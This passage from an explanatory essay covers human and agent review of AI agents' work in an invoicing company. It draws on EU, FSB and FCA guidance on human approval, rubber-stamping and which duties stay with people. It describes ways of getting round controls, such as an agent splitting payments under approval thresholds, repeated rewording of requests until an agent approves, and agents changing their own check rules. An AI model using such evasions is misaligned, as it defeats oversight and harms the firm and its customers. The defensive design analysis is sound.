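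The refusal rate can be combined with a catch rate from seeded faults to estimate roughly how many faults a reviewer misses, which the refusal rate alone can't show. Suppose Tom refuses 6 changes in a month because of genuine faults and his catch rate is 70%. There were probably 8 or 9 faulty changes in total, so he missed 2 or 3. If his catch rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%, he could have missed as few as 1 or as many as 6 or 7.

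Managers should not set a target for refusals. A reviewer who has to refuse 5% of changes will find 5% to refuse, whether or not they contain faults. Managers also should not abolish a check only because it rarely stops anything. Pan notes that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability, and a second signature can deter fraud. But a company that keeps a check for those reasons should not count it as protection against mistakes.

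### Signs that a check is failing

Most of these signs have an innocent explanation, so they are reasons to run a test with seeded faults, but they don't prove that anyone has been careless.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve long changes within a minute or two | Nobody is reading them | The reviewer had already studied an earlier version |
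| The number of changes doubles but review hours stay the same | Each change gets half the attention | More of the changes are trivial |
| Approvals without comments increase | Approval has become a habit | The agents' work has improved |
| The catch rate drops late in the day or after many approvals | Fatigue | Too few seeded faults to tell |
| One reviewer approves nearly all of one engineer's work | The engineer chooses a lenient reviewer, or the two have an understanding | Only that reviewer knows the code |
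| Reviewers cannot name any evidence beyond the agent's summary | The check is primed | The change needs no other evidence |
| Managers or colleagues often override refusals | The reviewer has no real power to refuse | The reviewer refuses good work |
| Customers report faults that the reviewer was supposed to catch | The reviewer lacks time, knowledge or evidence | A single difficult case |

If a test confirms the problem, reminding the reviewer to be careful is unlikely to fix it, because the reviewer will still have the same number of changes to check in the same hours. The company can give reviewers more time, send the change to somebody who knows the contracts, or move more of the checking to held-out tests. If it can do none of these, it should cap the high-risk changes that agents may submit each day at the number people can examine properly. Tom has two hours a day for such changes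 and needs half an hour for each, so his limit is four.

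## Which duties rules and accountability leave with people

Very few rules require a person to perform a particular duty. Financial regulators mostly let each firm decide when an agent needs human approval, then hold the firm and its managers responsible for the outcome. A company that sells invoicing software has even more freedom, so it must decide for itself which duties to keep with people. The usual argument for keeping duties with people, that nobody can punish an agent, is weaker than it appears.

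### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is unusual in requiring two human checkers. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people by their faces or other features without their active involvement, usually by comparing camera images with a database. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

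The software is the maker here, and the two people are checkers. They must check "separately", which rules out the primed checks that nurses often make. If a guard says "that's him" before a colleague has looked at the images, the colleague's check is no longer separate.

The EU's requirement for a second person does not cover code changes, payments, or systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a face login for a banking app. EU or national law can also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The requirement is binding law, but the EU has postponed its application from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

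### What financial regulators ask for

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) deals with agents more directly. The FSB, or Financial Stability Board, coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and it published this draft for comment on 10 June 2026. In the part on human oversight, it describes steps that financial institutions take:

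- Staff who did not design or develop a system monitor it after deployment.
- Each agent has its own identifier.
- The institution defines which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval, such as high-risk steps or steps outside the agent's original scope.
- Transactions above a certain value need "human approval or dual authorisation".
- Agents have no direct access to payment systems, so a person has to execute the payment.
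- Someone investigates when people approve everything an agent recommends, or overrule it so often that it seems to be pursuing the wrong goal.

Keeping a system's designers from monitoring it is a form of separation of duties. The wording on large transactions is less clear. It lists dual authorisation as an alternative to human approval, so a bank could conclude that two agents are enough, even if one person directs both. Design Pty, a company that responded to the consultation, pointed out that the draft treats human approval as a control without explaining how someone creates an approval, what evidence it leaves and how anyone can verify it later. Approval binding and a protected log would supply much of that evidence.

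The FSB published its final report on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. Neither CNA's article nor PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) mentions dual authorisation, so it is unclear whether the final report kept that example from the draft. A bank that wants to cite it should check the final text.

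An approval trigger based only on the value of each payment is easy to get around. If payments above £10,000 need a person's approval, an agent or whoever directs it can split a £48,000 payment into five of £9,600. A better trigger would use the total sent to the same supplier over a month, and would also cover payments to new suppliers or recently changed bank details, whatever the amount.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". CNA reports that the FSB instead says firms should recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gets new tools or prompts. The FSB was probably right to drop the comparison, since personnel controls rely partly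 on things an agent lacks, such as a career to lose.

None of this is binding. In its draft, the FSB called the practices a menu, not an international standard, and the FSB's decisions create no legal rights or obligations. The industry group GFMA (2026) asked the FSB not to let its practices and case studies become prescriptive rules.

### Named managers in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took a similar approach in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice published on 19 October. It contains 20 short case studies and covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

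Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the FCA's paper creates no new regulatory expectations, but that a firm should be able to name who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using them. The FCA also wants human oversight to be more than a formality. It found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise a problem or challenge a decision, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

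The binding rules predate the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing their customers foreseeable harm. The review leaves both unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026).

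The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that, in later guidance on agents, the FCA said a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whoever built the system. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that a customer's agent instructs. A bank could therefore refuse supplier payments that a company's agent prepares and releases.

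More detailed rules may follow. The FCA plans to work with other regulators and AI developers on a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

The US banking agencies' guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, excludes agentic AI. A bank still has its ordinary duty to keep sound controls, but it can't use this guidance to decide whether an agent may approve a payment.

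A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA suggests that agents with the power to approve are still unusual. Of the 105 firms that responded in full, 80% had deployed agents, but they used them mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These firms don't represent the whole sector.

### Three views of who may check

One view is that the checker must always be a person, because people may know things that nobody wrote down and have something to lose if they approve a fraud. The EU has adopted this view for biometric matches, where a mistake harms someone who may not have known that a system was monitoring them. If people had to check all work, reviewers would soon run out of time. The FSB's triggers are more selective, since they specify when an agent must ask, which implies that it need not ask at other times.

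Another view is that agents may check other agents while people set the rules and examine samples. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) reads the FSB's draft as a step towards this, shaped by limits on how much people can review. The draft accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring, although firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability". According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the Mills Review describes a spectrum along which people move from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes.

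This arrangement suits work that the company can easily reverse. If an agent approves the wrong late fee, a sample may reveal the fault within days and the company can refund its customers. If the agent approves a payment to a fraudster, the money will probably be gone before anyone checks a sample. Two agents can also make the same error, and people who check only a few cases may take a long time to notice it.

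The remaining view is that an agent may check a human maker. The FCA plans something close to this, an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale-market transactions, so that its staff can do more complex work, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). Some evidence suggests that software can check routine decisions better than people can. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, an automated check blocked most dangerous commands, while people refused few of them.

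A reviewing agent that can only block changes poses much less risk than one that can also approve them. If a change still needs Tom's approval, the worst the agent can do is hold up good work, so Tom or Priya needs a way to appeal to another person. If the agent's approval replaces Tom's, any fault it misses can reach customers.

A dishonest maker can also keep trying. A clerk who asks a colleague to approve a false invoice takes a serious risk the first time, but could reword the request to an agent all afternoon. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is:

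$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Real attempts would not be independent, so 64% is only an illustration. The company can remove most of this advantage by limiting the number of attempts and sending every refusal to someone other than the maker.

### The argument from punishment

Many people would still want a person in charge of the decisive step because of accountability. The argument runs as follows:

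1. Separation of duties deters fraud because an employer or a court can punish each party.
2. Nobody can punish an agent.
3. Therefore, someone who can suffer punishment must hold the decisive duty, meaning the one without which the action cannot go ahead.

The argument concerns deterrence, so it gives no reason to prefer a person for catching honest mistakes.

The claim about deterrence combines two different fears. The maker fears that the checker will report the attempt, and the checker fears the consequences of joining in. The maker's fear doesn't depend on whether anyone can punish the checker. Suppose a clerk would gain G from a fraud and lose L if the checker reported it, which happens with probability q. If every unreported attempt succeeds, a purely calculating clerk would try only if:

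$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad q < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Suppose a clerk stands to gain £48,000 from a fraud and, if caught, to lose £500,000 in future earnings and legal costs. If the clerk weighs only the expected gain and loss, a chance of being caught above about 8.8% is enough to deter the fraud, so an agent that reported one attempt in ten would be enough. Real clerks don't calculate this precisely, and some will underestimate the risk. But an agent can deter people even though it can't be punished itself, as long as it reports what it refuses and somebody acts on the reports.

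The checker's fear has no such replacement. Without that fear, adding a second party can make matters worse, as in Schikora's bribery game. With an agent as checker, the company has to rely on restricted permissions and keeping the maker away from the agent's instructions. These controls can be stronger than fear, but a dishonest clerk could then bribe the administrator who grants the permissions, so the administrator needs a checker too.

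The claim that nobody can punish an agent is broadly right. Developers can train a model away from bad conduct by reducing its reward, as Alibaba's Qwen team did, and a company can withdraw an agent that misbehaves. Neither gives the company a threat that would reliably stop a particular agent from approving a particular payment. However, a person directs the agent, and an employer can discipline that person. If a member of the security team owns the reviewing agent, they can answer for its approvals without having seen each one.

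People can keep the decisive duties even when no person approves individual payments. Suppose Alice allows an agent to pay suppliers on an approved list up to £500 at a time, and Bob maintains the list. To steal a large sum, a thief would have to get onto Bob's list and persuade Alice to raise the limit. The decisive duties are now maintaining the list, which Bob does, and setting the limit, which Alice does.

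This works only if the limit covers the total as well as each payment. An agent that made 100 false payments of £500 in a day would lose £50,000, but a daily cap of £2,000 would limit the loss to £2,000. Alice also must not be able to change the limit alone. The argument supports a rule that whoever attempts serious harm should need a decision from another person who has something to lose. That decision can be about a rule or a single payment.

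### A signature without control

A company could satisfy even this rule by finding someone to sign. If Tom has too little time to read each change, he will sign every approval but have little influence over what reaches customers. When something goes wrong, his managers can point to his signature and blame him, although he did not choose his workload. The people who chose it are better protected than they would have been without him. His signature may also make the system less safe, because others will assume that someone has checked the work.

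This is a serious objection to how many companies use human approval. Punishing Tom would not deter the next failure either, because he could avoid blame only by refusing nearly everything, and his managers would probably replace him if he did.

People should answer for what they control. Tom should answer for a fault that he had the time and evidence to find. The manager who set the number of changes should answer for the faults that Tom had no time to find. The FCA helps by asking senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks of AI in their own areas. A manager who knew that Tom was approving a change every few minutes would have difficulty showing that they had taken those steps. The checks for rubber-stamping in the FSB's draft would provide some of the evidence.

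This reply is weaker outside finance. No regulator is likely to ask the invoicing company's managers what steps they took, so the company has to write the division of responsibility into its own policies and follow it even when the person at fault is senior. If the company can't give Tom enough time, it should stop asking for his approval on those changes and record that only software checks them, and whoever made that decision is then accountable for it.

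### The duties to keep with people

The table lists the duties that people should keep, with the help that agents can give. Only some of them rest on law.

| Duty for people | What agents may do | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptance criteria | Draft examples and point out ambiguities | Judgement |
| Changing the rules of the checks, including approval triggers and agents' permissions | Propose changes | Judgement |
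| Approving costly acts that are hard to reverse | Prepare evidence, and refuse | Judgement, with support from the FSB's non-binding guidance |
| Confirming a remote biometric match | Suggest the match | EU law from December 2027, with exceptions |
| Deciding appeals against an agent's refusal | Collect the records | Judgement |
| Independent audit | Search the full log for anomalies | Law for the accounts of many companies, judgement for agent workflows |
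| Answering for the result | Nothing | Law, through financial regulation for UK banks and general company and contract law elsewhere |

Acceptance criteria come first because every later check depends on them. They also take little of the finance manager's time, because the manager has to interpret the contract once per rule instead of once per change.

The rules that set the checks need even more protection, since anyone who can change them can remove every other duty in the table. An agent may suggest, perhaps correctly, that help pages no longer need Tom's approval, but it should not be able to make that change itself.

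A person's approval of an act that is hard to reverse is worth having only if the person can examine the act properly. The company should therefore require approval for only a small number of these acts, such as changes to how the program calculates tax, large payments, and deletions of customer records.

The auditor should be someone who neither wrote the rules nor approved the work. Agents can help by reading far more of the log than a person could, but a model that made and checked the changes might miss the same errors again when it audits them.

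Agents can do most of the remaining work, including writing code and tests, doing the first review, rejecting faulty changes and installing approved versions. An agent can also give final approval for a change that the company can quickly reverse, if neither the maker nor anyone who directs the maker controls that agent. This combines the three views: agents check agents on reversible work, agents can block a person's work, and people decide when a mistake would be serious and permanent.

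The company should go through the list again whenever it gives an agent a new tool. Suppose it lets the coding agent email customers about changes to their invoices. Until then, the company could reverse all of the agent's unsupervised work within minutes. Nobody can recall an email to 400 customers, so a person should approve the message before the agent sends it.
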